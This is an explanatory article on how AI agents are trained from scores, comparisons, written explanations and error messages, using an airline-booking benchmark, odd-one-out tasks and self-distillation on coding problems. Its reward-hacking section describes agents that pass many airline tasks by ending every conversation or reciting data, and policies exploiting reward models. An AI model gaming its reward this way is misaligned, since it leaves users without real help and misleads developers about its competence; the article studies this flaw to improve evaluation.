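# Automatically Generated Feedback and Human Annotation in the Training of AI Agents

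## What feedback on a trajectory is and who can produce it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that observes a situation and acts on it, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a number, the reward, after some or all of its actions, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. A single reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which step went wrong, and for many tasks nobody has a formula for the right reward. Researchers have therefore turned to richer feedback in the form of statements about what the agent did, why that was right or wrong, and how well it was done. A program can compute this feedback, a second AI model can write it, or people can supply it by annotating records of the agent's behaviour.

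### A booking that goes wrong

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline service desk to test agents. The agent, a language model, talks with a passenger played by another language model and uses the airline's software to search for flights and make reservations. In one task, the passenger wants the cheapest economy flight from New York to Seattle on 20 May that leaves no earlier than 11 a.m. She has a credit card and two travel certificates, worth $100 and $250, but can use only one of the certificates. Both direct flights leave too early. Two connections through Atlanta leave late enough, one at 6 p.m. for $261 and one at 7 p.m. for $255, so the agent should book the 7 p.m. connection and charge $250 to the larger certificate and $5 to the card.

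The agent uses its policy to choose each action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For instance, after the search results arrive, the policy might give a high probability to offering the passenger both connections and a lower one to offering only the first. In current agents, the function is usually a large neural network.

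A trajectory is the record of one attempt by an agent. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents a web agent's trajectory as an observation of the page, the agent's reasoning and action, the next observation, and so on to the final page. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of the starting state, the probability the policy gave to each action taken, and the probability of each change that followed in the environment. Training can change only the probabilities the policy gives to actions, and it aims for a policy whose trajectories earn the highest total reward on average.

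Now suppose the agent finds both connections but offers the passenger only the one at 6 p.m. Her instructions are to say nothing unless asked, so she accepts. The agent books it with $250 from the certificate and $11 from the card, and she pays $6 too much.

### What a program, a model and a person can report

In τ-bench, a program grades the attempt. It compares the airline's database at the end of the conversation with a goal state prepared in advance, and it searches the agent's messages for any facts the passenger needed. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the reward is their product. Here the flight number and the card charge differ from the goal, so the reward is 0. The program reads the database directly, so the agent's assurances cannot change the result. The software also returns an error message during the attempt if the agent enters a payment method that is missing from the passenger's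 profile. However, the 6 p.m. connection is a valid booking and causes no error, so the only feedback is the 0 at the end.

Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since an agent can reach the right final state while breaking a rule, such as by acting before the customer has confirmed. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a later test that includes an airline agent, uses a language model to score compliance with the airline's rules, but gives that score zero weight in the result.

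A model that reads the trajectory can write a critique: "The search also returned a 7 p.m. connection for $255. The agent should have offered both, or asked whether price mattered." Unlike the score of 0, this locates the error. But the critique is less certain than it sounds, because nobody asked the passenger about price and she never mentioned it. A model that has only the transcript must guess at a preference that the goal state already contains. In other cases, the transcript lacks the evidence needed to judge success. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a travel task in which a booking request returns "submitted", with a note that the result is not yet confirmed. The ticket exists in only one of the task's two versions, but the reply is identical in both, so the transcript can show whether the agent succeeded only if the agent checks the list of bookings.

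Models that judge trajectories often receive less than the full transcript. In one design that Lù and colleagues tested, the judge receives the agent's reasoning and actions plus the final page. In another, it receives a model-written summary of how the pages changed. A model can also judge a partial trajectory, before the agent has finished the task.

People usually annotate a trajectory after the attempt is over. The six experts working for Lù and colleagues reviewed each trajectory's screenshots, actions and reasoning and answered three questions: did the agent reach the goal, did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and did it get stuck repeating actions? If the screenshots weren't enough to decide, they could open the website. An annotator given the passenger's instructions would answer "no" to all three for the 6 p.m. booking. A person who flies often might add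 that the cheaper connection leaves 30 minutes to change planes in Atlanta while the more expensive one leaves 90, and that many travellers would gladly pay six dollars for the extra hour. A capable model could also produce this remark, but the program cannot, because it only measures agreement with a goal that somebody set beforehand.

Yao and colleagues wrote the goal states by hand and reworded each passenger's instructions until only one outcome was possible. They also ran each task in a companion set on retail orders more than 40 times to find the faulty ones. An automatic check therefore still depends on human labour, but people specify each task once instead of judging every attempt at it.

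A mistake in the specification then affects every verdict. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 while testing its model Claude Opus 4.5 on the successor to τ-bench. The airline's rules forbade changes to basic economy flights but allowed a change of cabin, so the model upgraded passengers first and then changed their flights. The specified outcome was a refusal, so the model was marked down. Its written reasoning showed that it had looked for a solution within the rules, but comparing databases shows only that two states differ. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, which also repaired other faults, the model's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%.

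### The forms that feedback can take

Both people and programs can give feedback as a bare score or as a sentence. The table shows the common forms for the 6 p.m. booking.

| Form | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number or a pass/fail mark for one trajectory | 0 |
| Comparison | A choice between two trajectories | The attempt that booked the 7 p.m. connection is better |
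| Correction | A change to what the agent did | Offer both connections before booking |
| Description | A statement of what happened | The agent booked the 6 p.m. connection for $261 |
| Explanation | A link between the situation, the behaviour and the structure of the task | The booking is wrong because a cheaper connection met every condition and the passenger wanted the lowest price |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) puts several of these forms into one mathematical scheme, in which the person giving feedback always chooses from a set of options. The options are the numbers on a scale for a rating, two trajectories for a comparison, and the possible changes to a trajectory for a correction. Feedback also varies in how much behaviour it covers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes feedback on a single step, on a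 segment and on a whole episode. The booking agent would learn far more if the same 0 were attached to the message that left out the cheaper flight.

The definition of an explanation comes from *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022). If an agent turns on an oven, "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" is an explanation because it ties the action to a goal. "The oven is silver" is true but explains nothing unless the colour matters to the task. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is vague, and they count a description as an explanation when it picks out properties relevant to the task.

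When people choose how to give feedback, they mix these forms. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) reports an experiment in which 104 pairs played a teaching game, with one partner sending the other written messages. Evaluation, such as praise, appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions of what to aim for in 34%, and direct instructions in only 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move to evaluation as their learners improved.

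### What training does with feedback

The most direct use of feedback is as reward. A score can serve as it stands. A comparison cannot, and yet comparisons are often what developers collect, because people find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to grade one on an absolute scale, as *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes. The usual solution is a reward model: a second neural network that learns from many comparisons to give any trajectory a score, r. It rests on a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

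P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The formula starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that A's probability of winning is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the expression above. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

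Suppose an untrained reward model gives a score of 2 to attempt A, which booked the $255 connection, and a score of 1 to attempt B, which booked the $261 connection. The formula predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Lambert gives the training loss as the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's actual choice. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the annotator has the short connection in mind and picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training pulls the scores towards each other nearly three times as strongly. After thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can score trajectories that no annotator has read, and those scores serve as the agent's reward. The formula does not require the annotator to be human. When a model makes the comparisons or assigns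 the scores, researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). When a fixed check such as τ-bench's computes the reward, they call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A sentence of feedback must be converted into a number before it can serve as reward, but training can use it in other ways, such as having the agent predict it. Lampinen and colleagues added an output to their agent's network and trained it to produce an explanation of what had just happened. This prediction task shaped the internal representations that the policy also used. The explanations changed neither the reward nor the agent's inputs, so the agent did not need them after training.

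Feedback can also serve as a new instruction for an old trajectory, which is called relabelling. Suppose an agent was asked for the cheapest ticket and instead booked the 6 p.m. connection to Seattle. It failed the task, but its trajectory correctly demonstrates how to book that connection. If a person or a model writes an instruction asking for that booking and attaches it to the trajectory, the failure becomes a usable example. Relabelling requires an accurate description of what the agent did.

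Feedback can also go to a teacher as extra context. In the method of *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is the agent's own model. The model attempts a task, and the environment or a judge returns text, such as an error message. The same model then rereads the task with that text and assigns new probabilities to each word fragment of its first attempt. Training moves the policy, which doesn't see the text, towards those probabilities. For the booking agent, the words that offered only one connection would become less likely, while the competent search before them would change little. A single reward for the whole attempt cannot make that distinction. In the related method of *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model writes a second attempt after reading a critique, and training teaches it to produce the improved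 version on the first try.

Both methods need useful feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) formalizes this as a requirement that the model with the feedback earn at least as much expected reward as the model without it. A critique that blamed the search instead of the omitted offer could violate this requirement, and the model in training would then learn the teacher's error.

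### Reward hacking

Feedback is a proxy for what the developers want, so an agent can engage in reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the right outcome leaves the database unchanged, for example because the rules do not allow the refund that the passenger demands, and the check does not require the agent to say anything in particular. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that immediately ends every conversation without doing anything passes 38% of the airline tasks, and one that recites all the data it can find passes 40%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests by Yao and colleagues, passed 35.2%.

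Researchers wrote those two agents to expose the flaw and did not train them. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so an agent trained on this check would have an incentive to stay silent wherever silence earns reward. A reward model has the same weakness, since a policy may find behaviour that the model scores highly but that no annotator would have liked.

### The choice that Lampinen and colleagues faced

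In a study of explanations that first appeared in 2021, Lampinen and colleagues had agents move through small simulated rooms and pick out the object that differed from the rest. The simulator held the full state of each room, so it could automatically write a correct explanation while the agent acted and fit it to the agent's latest choice. One such message stated that the choice was incorrect, that shape was the relevant dimension, and that other objects were squares too. The researchers noted that people could have written the explanations instead, as annotations of past trajectories.

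A simulator can generate comments on every attempt of the current policy, even if there are millions. Human annotators work from recordings, and training may have changed the policy by the time their comments reach the agent. But a simulator's explanations can cover only what its programmers built into it, and few tasks outside the laboratory come with a program that contains the right answer. For tasks without one, Lampinen and colleagues considered using large pretrained models to produce descriptions, but warned that these models may lack knowledge of a task's causal structure or fail in unfamiliar domains. In such cases, they wrote, human annotation might be necessary, and it might be worth collecting because explaining comes naturally to people.

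## The case for explanations written by the environment

A program with access to a simulator's full state can write accurate feedback on each action as it happens. McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Is Feedback All You Need?*, did this in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds where an agent follows instructions such as "pick up the yellow box". Their program returned a sentence explaining the failure when the agent attempted something impossible, such as walking through a closed door, and a sentence identifying any part of the goal the agent completed. Agents trained with this feedback coped better with unfamiliar rooms and objects, and they could benefit even without it at test time.

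Lampinen and colleagues make the fullest case for explanations written by the environment. They built a task that agents learn poorly from reward, then varied the explanations to find out which properties mattered.

### The odd-one-out task

Each episode puts the agent in a room with four objects, one of which is unique in a single respect. In the 2D version, the objects vary in colour, texture, shape and position. The 3D version uses size instead of shape. A 2D room might contain these objects:

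| Object | Colour | Texture | Shape | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Striped | Triangle | Corner |
| 2 | Red | Solid | Square | Centre |
| 3 | Blue | Solid | Triangle | Centre |
| 4 | Blue | Solid | Square | Corner |

Object 1 is the odd one out because it is the only striped object. An agent that compared only the first three objects could not tell, since object 2 would look like the only square and object 3 like the only blue object. The agent earns a reward of 1 for choosing the odd one out and 0 for any other choice.

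The simulator produces two kinds of explanation. A property explanation appears when the agent is next to an object, before it chooses. For object 1, it would be "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". A reward explanation appears after the choice. If the agent chose object 1, it would be "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". If the agent chose object 4, it would be "Incorrect because other objects are blue solid squares or in-the-corner", which gives every reason object 4 is wrong without revealing the right answer.

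### How the agent learns from an explanation

The agent predicts each explanation through an extra output of its network. A visual network turns the image of the room into a list of numbers, and a memory network combines this with what the agent saw earlier and the last reward it received. The resulting vector feeds several outputs. One is the policy, one estimates future reward, and one produces the explanation word by word. Leaving aside an optional output that reconstructs the image, training minimises

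L = L_RL + λ · L_expl, where L_expl = −Σ log p(wᵢ)

Here L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, and p(wᵢ) is the probability the agent assigned to the i-th word of the actual explanation. The sum of negative logarithms is the cross-entropy loss. The weight λ was 0.033 in the main experiments.

Suppose the agent is facing a triangle. If it spreads its probability evenly over the 11 possible shapes, the word for the shape adds 2.4 to the loss. If it gives "triangle" a probability of 90%, the word adds only 0.1. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the explanation output and the visual and memory networks behind it. The policy takes the same vector as input, so it can use whatever those networks have learned to represent.

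Researchers call an extra prediction of this kind an auxiliary task. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) popularised the approach with targets that an agent could take from its ordinary experience. Explanations also require somebody to decide first which facts about the task are worth predicting.

### Success with and without explanations

Random choice among four objects succeeds 25% of the time. Lampinen and colleagues report these average success rates at the end of training:

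| Task | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, 2D | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, 3D | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Learning to experiment, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Learning to experiment, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

The 61.9% in 2D came from partial learning. Without explanations, agents solved episodes where position was the relevant dimension and some where colour was, but they hardly learned shape and texture, which are harder for a visual network to extract from pixels. When the researchers restricted the task to position and colour, agents without explanations learned just as fast as those with them, so explanations help only when the task includes features that are hard to learn.

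Another experiment made the training data ambiguous. The correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations chose the uniquely coloured object 55% of the time, the uniquely shaped one 24% and the uniquely textured one 15%. Agents trained to predict explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature 96% of the time for colour, 88% for shape and 86% for texture. The rewards were identical in every condition, so the explanations alone determined which rule the agents learned. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, found the same pattern in agents that only imitated an expert's recorded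 actions.

The explanations steered agents towards texture almost as effectively as towards colour, and the reward favoured neither. If the simulator's author had picked the wrong feature, the explanations would presumably have steered agents towards it just as well.

In the experiments on learning to experiment, each episode had four trials. Only one dimension counted throughout the episode, and the agent could not observe which. No object was unique at the start of the first three trials, but the agent had a "magic wand" that could change the colour, shape or texture of one adjacent object per trial. If it made an object uniquely square, picked it up and received a reward, shape was the dimension that counted. On the fourth trial the wand stopped working, and the room held one object with a unique colour, one with a unique shape and one with a unique texture. The right choice on this trial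 earned a reward of 10 instead of 1, so the agent could earn more by using the early trials as experiments.

On the easy levels, the objects started with matching features, and the agent could pick up whichever one it had transformed. On the hard levels, the features came in pairs. If the agent turned one of two red objects blue to match two others, it had to pick the remaining red object, which was now the odd one out. The reward explanations in these episodes also identified the relevant dimension. An agent had to remember which changes had earned a reward both to predict these explanations and to choose correctly on the fourth trial.

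### Which explanations help

Lampinen and colleagues tested whether an explanation must respond to what the agent has just done to help it learn. In one control, the simulator sent messages on about 10% of steps, choosing at random from all the explanations possible in the current room. These messages were true of the room but did not depend on the agent's behaviour. In the basic 2D task, agents still learned from them, though much more slowly. In the wand task, agents learned only when explanations responded to their behaviour. Messages drawn at random from all possible rooms had no benefit in any experiment, which shows that predicting structured text was not enough by itself.

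The control for behaviour changed both the timing and the content of the messages, so it can't fully separate their effects. A message about a distant object may be hard to learn from because the agent isn't looking at the object. Whatever the cause, a fixed set of true statements about a room was a poor substitute for feedback on the current attempt.

How much each kind of explanation helped also depended on the task. In the 2D task, agents could learn with either kind, but they learned much faster with both. In 3D, where the agent often has to compare objects from memory, property explanations helped more. In the hard wand task, agents needed reward explanations to learn at all and both kinds to master the task within the training budget.

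*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on 60 grid-world tasks in which the agent must discover hidden rules, for example that bringing two objects together creates a third. The agent predicts five templated lines covering its position, the goal, the current subgoal, whether its last action brought it closer, and what it is carrying. The paper compares it with an otherwise identical agent that doesn't make these predictions. Both agents receive a reward only at the end of an episode.

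Both agents did well when the goal object was already in the room. When the agent had to create the object and then reach or hold it, the predicting agent did better on all 15 tasks. On harder tasks, where one object had to go beside another, it did better on 40%, and neither agent solved the rest. Both failed on the hardest tasks, which required lining objects up along the way.

The content of the text mattered here too. On one task that Nasir and colleagues examined closely, an agent that predicted only the goal and subgoal earned a return of about 0.1, even though those lines identified what it had to do. An agent that predicted its position and the effect of its last action did much better. But an agent that predicted everything except the action line also performed well, so the text doesn't always need to comment explicitly on the latest action.

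### Why prediction can work where reward fails

Reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to how much better the outcome was than expected. Suppose an untrained agent happens to choose the striped triangle in the corner and earns a reward of 1. Training makes similar choices more likely, but which choices count as similar depends on what the agent's internal vector already represents. If the vector captures position clearly and texture barely at all, the update mostly favours corners. In the next episode, an object in a corner may be the wrong choice, and the update then disfavours corners, so the agent never gets a consistent signal to represent texture. The explanation loss, by contrast, penalises the agent whenever it stands next to an object and cannot identify its texture, even in episodes where texture is irrelevant to the reward.

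If an agent choosing at random has a 25% chance of success, a pass/fail mark carries about 0.8 bits of information. A property explanation in 2D picks out one of 19 × 11 × 6 × 4 = 5,016 combinations of colour, shape, texture and position, so it carries up to 12 bits, and the agent can receive several explanations in an episode.

But the quantity of information alone cannot explain the benefit. In the main 2D experiments, every agent also had to reconstruct the image of the room, which contains all of those attributes and far more. Agents with reconstruction but no explanations still stalled at 62%, while agents with explanations but no reconstruction learned well. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the difference to relevance, since a reconstruction loss treats every pixel alike, while an explanation describes the few facts on which the task depends. They also found that agents became good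 at predicting the explanations well before they mastered the task, which is consistent with agents learning a representation first and then building a policy on it.

Direct lessons in the same features were less effective. In half the episodes, the researchers gave some agents an instruction such as "red" and rewarded them for choosing the matching object. These agents learned the odd-one-out task no better than agents without such lessons.

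Later work with language models also found that predicting relevant information helped more than predicting the complete response. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model for simulated household tasks to predict either the environment's next response or a summary of what it needed to know before acting. After further training with imitation and reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on 74.0% of tasks with neither kind of prediction training, 76.8% with next-response prediction and 83.1% with summary prediction. A second language model wrote the summaries from recorded interactions, so they did not come directly from the simulator.

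In chess, a program can compute every consequence of a move. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 100,000 positions labelled with the best move. Adding 200,000 automatically generated exercises on legal moves and resulting positions raised its accuracy from 20.6% to 22.6%, while tripling the number of best-move examples instead raised it to 22.2%. Exercises on how moves change the board helped more than exercises on counting pieces or rearranging the text of the position. The gain is modest, but the extra exercises require only the rules of chess, while best-move labels require a strong engine to analyse each position.

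Nasir and colleagues looked for the effect inside the network by measuring the effective rank of the agent's internal vector, roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies. The rank collapsed in the agent without explanations but not in the one with them. They note that the rank also rises when an agent learns to complete its task, so some of the difference may be a result of success rather than its cause. More generally, *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) observes that much remains unknown about how auxiliary tasks shape representations.

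### Explanations as input

Lampinen and colleagues found that letting agents read the explanations was no better than giving them none. Agents that both received the explanations and had to predict them did worse than agents that only predicted them, presumably because an agent can copy its input to its output without learning anything about the objects. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an earlier comparison in which agents that had to predict the depth of a scene did much better than agents that received a depth map.

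But the finding does not hold for every agent. Xi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had a simulator compare each action with an expert planner's and return comments on the last step and advice on the next. With these messages as input, their agent's average reward across four environments rose from about 38% of the maximum to 48%. One reason may be that a pretrained language network had already converted the sentences into meaningful vectors, whereas the odd-one-out agents started with no language training. Another is that GPT-4 continued to write messages during testing, based on the true state and the expert's actions, so some of the gain came from good advice during the test rather than better learning beforehand. Without messages at test, the agent did about as well as one that had never received them, and better in some environments.

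A language model can also use explanations in its prompt. In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter model a text version of the wand task, with four worked examples where only two of the three dimensions ever mattered. The model could then solve episodes where the third dimension mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It had already learned what an explanation is from ordinary text, so it did not need thousands of repetitions.

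A stronger objection to the case for explanations is that numbers might work just as well. The odd-one-out experiments compared explanations with image reconstruction and with extra lessons, but not with a score delivered at the same moments. *FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) made that comparison with agents that imitated a mixture of good and flawed demonstrations in a grid world. A program with access to the simulator's state labelled the steps with either sentences or numbers, using the same rules for both. Across all generalisation tests, agents succeeded 39% of the time with no feedback, 63% with sentences and 66% with numbers. Having the agents also predict the feedback raised success by about one percentage point with sentences and less than half a point with numbers.

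This suggests that much of the benefit in such tasks comes from marking the right steps, whatever form the marks take. That may not apply to the wand task, where a message identifies a hidden dimension that a single score could not express. The agents that read sentences also came to depend on them, and their performance collapsed when the researchers withheld the feedback or replaced it with random English.

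### What a simulator's author has to know

The evidence from Lampinen and colleagues is narrow. All the tasks are variations on finding the odd one out among four objects. Most conditions had two to five training runs, although the largest differences between conditions are far bigger than the variation between runs. The language uses fixed templates in which each attribute is a single token, so "in-the-corner" counts as one word. The researchers acknowledge that explanations may not be necessary, since an agent with enough data or more elaborate methods might learn most of these tasks from reward alone. Nasir and colleagues used 60 tasks and ten runs per condition, so their results are less likely to be due to chance, but their worlds are also small grids.

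The wording of templates can easily be varied. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase their simulator's messages in many ways, with the facts still coming from the simulator, and average reward rose by a further ten points, to 58%.

The need for somebody who already understands the task is much harder to remove. A simulator can write "the dimension is shape" only if it has a variable that stores the relevant dimension, and its programmers must have recognised that the agent should learn about this variable. Nasir and colleagues obtained their subgoals by working backwards from the goal through the hidden rules, which amounts to having a solution before training starts. Such explanations can teach agents only what the programmers already understand.

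### Where the true explanation is not available

Lampinen and colleagues suggested that pretrained models could substitute for the simulator, and gave property descriptions as their example. A model that has learned from captioned photographs can recognise a red triangle without access to a simulator's variables, and later researchers used such models to relabel what agents had done. But a captioning model could not provide the reward explanations in the wand task, because the relevant dimension changes from episode to episode and is invisible in any image. Agents could not learn that task without these explanations.

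The researchers fell back on human annotation for such cases, but they did not consider it a complete answer. Some of the most promising uses of deep learning, such as predicting protein structure, are in areas that people understand poorly and would struggle to explain. Forcing an agent to follow simple explanations could even do harm in a domain with no simple structure, though they thought an auxiliary prediction was less risky in this respect than a stricter constraint. They proposed that agents might first learn to explain in domains where people can teach them, and then apply the skill in others.

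McCallum and colleagues likewise concluded in 2025 that many physical domains will probably need human annotation or sophisticated reward models for feedback on individual steps, and that sentences may cost more to collect than scores. Outside simulators, programs can still return error messages and test results, but these cover only what the program was built to check.

Robotics researchers have tried to avoid some of the cost by generating explanations in simulation and training a model to produce them for real robots. *AHA* (2024) describes a program that deliberately spoils successful simulated demonstrations, so the cause of each failure is known. A vision-language model trained only on these examples could explain failures in recordings of real robots. However, *I-FailSense* (2025) reports that a model trained only on simulated data struggled to recognise failures in real recordings,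 where distracting objects are more common and the camera is less steady.

One difficulty is that the program can only produce failures its programmers thought to include. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026) points out that real failures are often subtle combinations of errors that nobody can list in advance. The system it describes learns from many pass/fail labels and far fewer written explanations, because explanations are expensive to obtain.

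## The case for error messages and test results as training signal

Researchers had to write a program to produce the explanations in the odd-one-out task, but ordinary software already produces information about its own execution. When a Python program divides by zero, the interpreter returns the type of error and the line where it occurred. A test suite returns the inputs for which a program gave the wrong output. This feedback takes few resources to produce and reflects what the agent's code did. Yet the usual way to train language models on programming tasks reduces it to a pass or a fail.

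### One number for a whole attempt

A standard way to learn from verifiable rewards, such as 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Training raises the probability of every token, or word fragment, in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming problem:

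| Attempt | Outcome | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes every test | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | Divides by zero on line 73 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Runs out of time | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Fails one test out of 40 | 0 | −0.25 |

The first 72 lines of attempt 2 may be correct, but their tokens get the same −0.25 as the faulty line. Attempt 4 needs only a small repair, but GRPO treats it the same as attempt 3.

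If attempt 1 had also failed, the average and all four advantages would be 0. The model would learn nothing, even though the environment had produced four different failure reports. This happens often on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 81% of its groups of four attempts and 66% of its groups of eight contain no success.

Long tasks make the first difficulty worse. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026), the announcement of a commercial coding model, describes attempts that are hundreds of thousands of tokens long. An agent may call a tool that doesn't exist, receive the message "Tool not found", and go on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely changes the final reward, so training hardly discourages it.

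### How a model re-scores its own answer

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, by Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, uses the feedback text that GRPO discards. In their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the agent's own model serves as the teacher after reading the feedback. In one example, they asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote `return list(range(1, n + 1))` and received the feedback "Don't include n."

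The teacher's prompt contains the question, the feedback and an instruction to solve the original question correctly. The training program places the first answer after this prompt and records the probability of each token, which is much faster than having the model write another answer. Training then minimises the gap between the model's predictions without the feedback and its predictions with it:

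L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

Here x is the question, f is the feedback, y₍<t₎ is the answer up to token t, and π gives the probabilities of the next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Each update changes the first set and holds the second fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

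The loss amounts to giving every possible next token its own advantage:

Aₜ(token) = log [ π(token | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(token | x, y₍<t₎) ]

Suppose that after `range(1, n` the model considers only two continuations, with these probabilities:

| Next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.90 | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| `)` | 0.10 | 0.80 | +2.08 |

This position adds 0.90 × log(0.90/0.20) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.80), or about 1.15, to the loss. At the word `return`, the feedback barely changes the model's probabilities, so the advantage is close to zero and training has little effect there. GRPO adjusts only the tokens the model wrote, whereas SDPO also raises the probability of the bracket it should have written. In practice, Hübotter and colleagues compute advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

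These advantages don't depend on a comparison between attempts, so the model can learn from a group in which every attempt failed. If one attempt succeeded, the teacher's prompt for the others includes it as a sample solution. The prompt includes the error message only when no solution is available.

The teacher changes during training because it is the same model that is being trained. When the researchers used the latest weights for the teacher, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. When they used a slow-moving average of past weights, the best accuracy was 49.3%.

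### Results on programming problems

The main experiment used 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. The model was trained and evaluated on the same problems, with a random half of the tests available during training. The result is therefore better evidence of how efficiently the model learned to solve those problems than of how it would do on new ones.

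Another experiment varied what the teacher received. These are the accuracies up to step 60 of training:

| Feedback in the teacher's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 39.9% |
| The model's own successful attempts | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 44.5% |

Training with error messages alone scored no higher than GRPO's final result, although GRPO had trained for longer. Most of SDPO's lead depends on combining error messages with successful attempts, and anyone running GRPO already has such attempts. Repeating the attempt being reviewed in the prompt made results worse because the teacher then tended to stick to it.

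The researchers also averaged SDPO's advantages into a single number for each attempt. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than the version with separate advantages for each token. The feedback therefore helped both to judge whole attempts and to find particular mistakes.

SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size. In the Qwen3 family, SDPO was only slightly better than GRPO on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and far better on the largest, with 8 billion. On an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was worse than GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at learning from text in a prompt, since the model acting as teacher has to work out what an error message implies.

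The clearest evidence for error messages comes from problems that the model almost never solves. The researchers took nine problems for which 64 attempts by Qwen3-8B had less than a 3% chance of including a success, and used SDPO to update the model on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases. Repeated sampling from the unchanged model found one in 41.5%, and a conversation in which the model could read its past feedback found one in 35.6%. One problem was solved only by SDPO, after 321 attempts. GRPO could not have started learning on that problem, since every reward before then was 0.

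On 78% of the hard problems in these experiments, the teacher, which is the model after it reads a single piece of feedback, never produced a correct new answer. It could still identify tokens that made the original attempt worse, and many small corrections eventually led to a solution. However, the sample was only nine problems, and it excluded any that none of the methods had solved.

### Critiques from a larger model

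*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, by Song, Chen and colleagues, studies much more detailed feedback. A language model with 235 billion parameters wrote critiques for a learner with 8 billion. The learner trained on the second answers it wrote after reading the critiques, rather than re-scoring its first answers as in SDPO.

GRPO's comparison can fail here for the opposite reason. If four first answers are wrong and the critiques lead to four correct second answers, the average reward of the second answers is 1 and each has an advantage of 0, so they don't teach the learner to answer questions that come without a critique. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers, which gives each corrected answer an advantage of 1. In a second method, the learner predicts the critique, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agents predicted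 explanations.

The learner solved 5.8% of logic puzzles about who is lying on its first try before training and 37.3% after GRPO. Training on second answers raised this to 80.2%, and predicting the critiques raised it to 88.0%. The gains were smaller in competition mathematics, where GRPO reached 52.6% on one test and the two methods reached 54.8% and 56.7%. Training on second answers worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, so the details in the critiques mattered.

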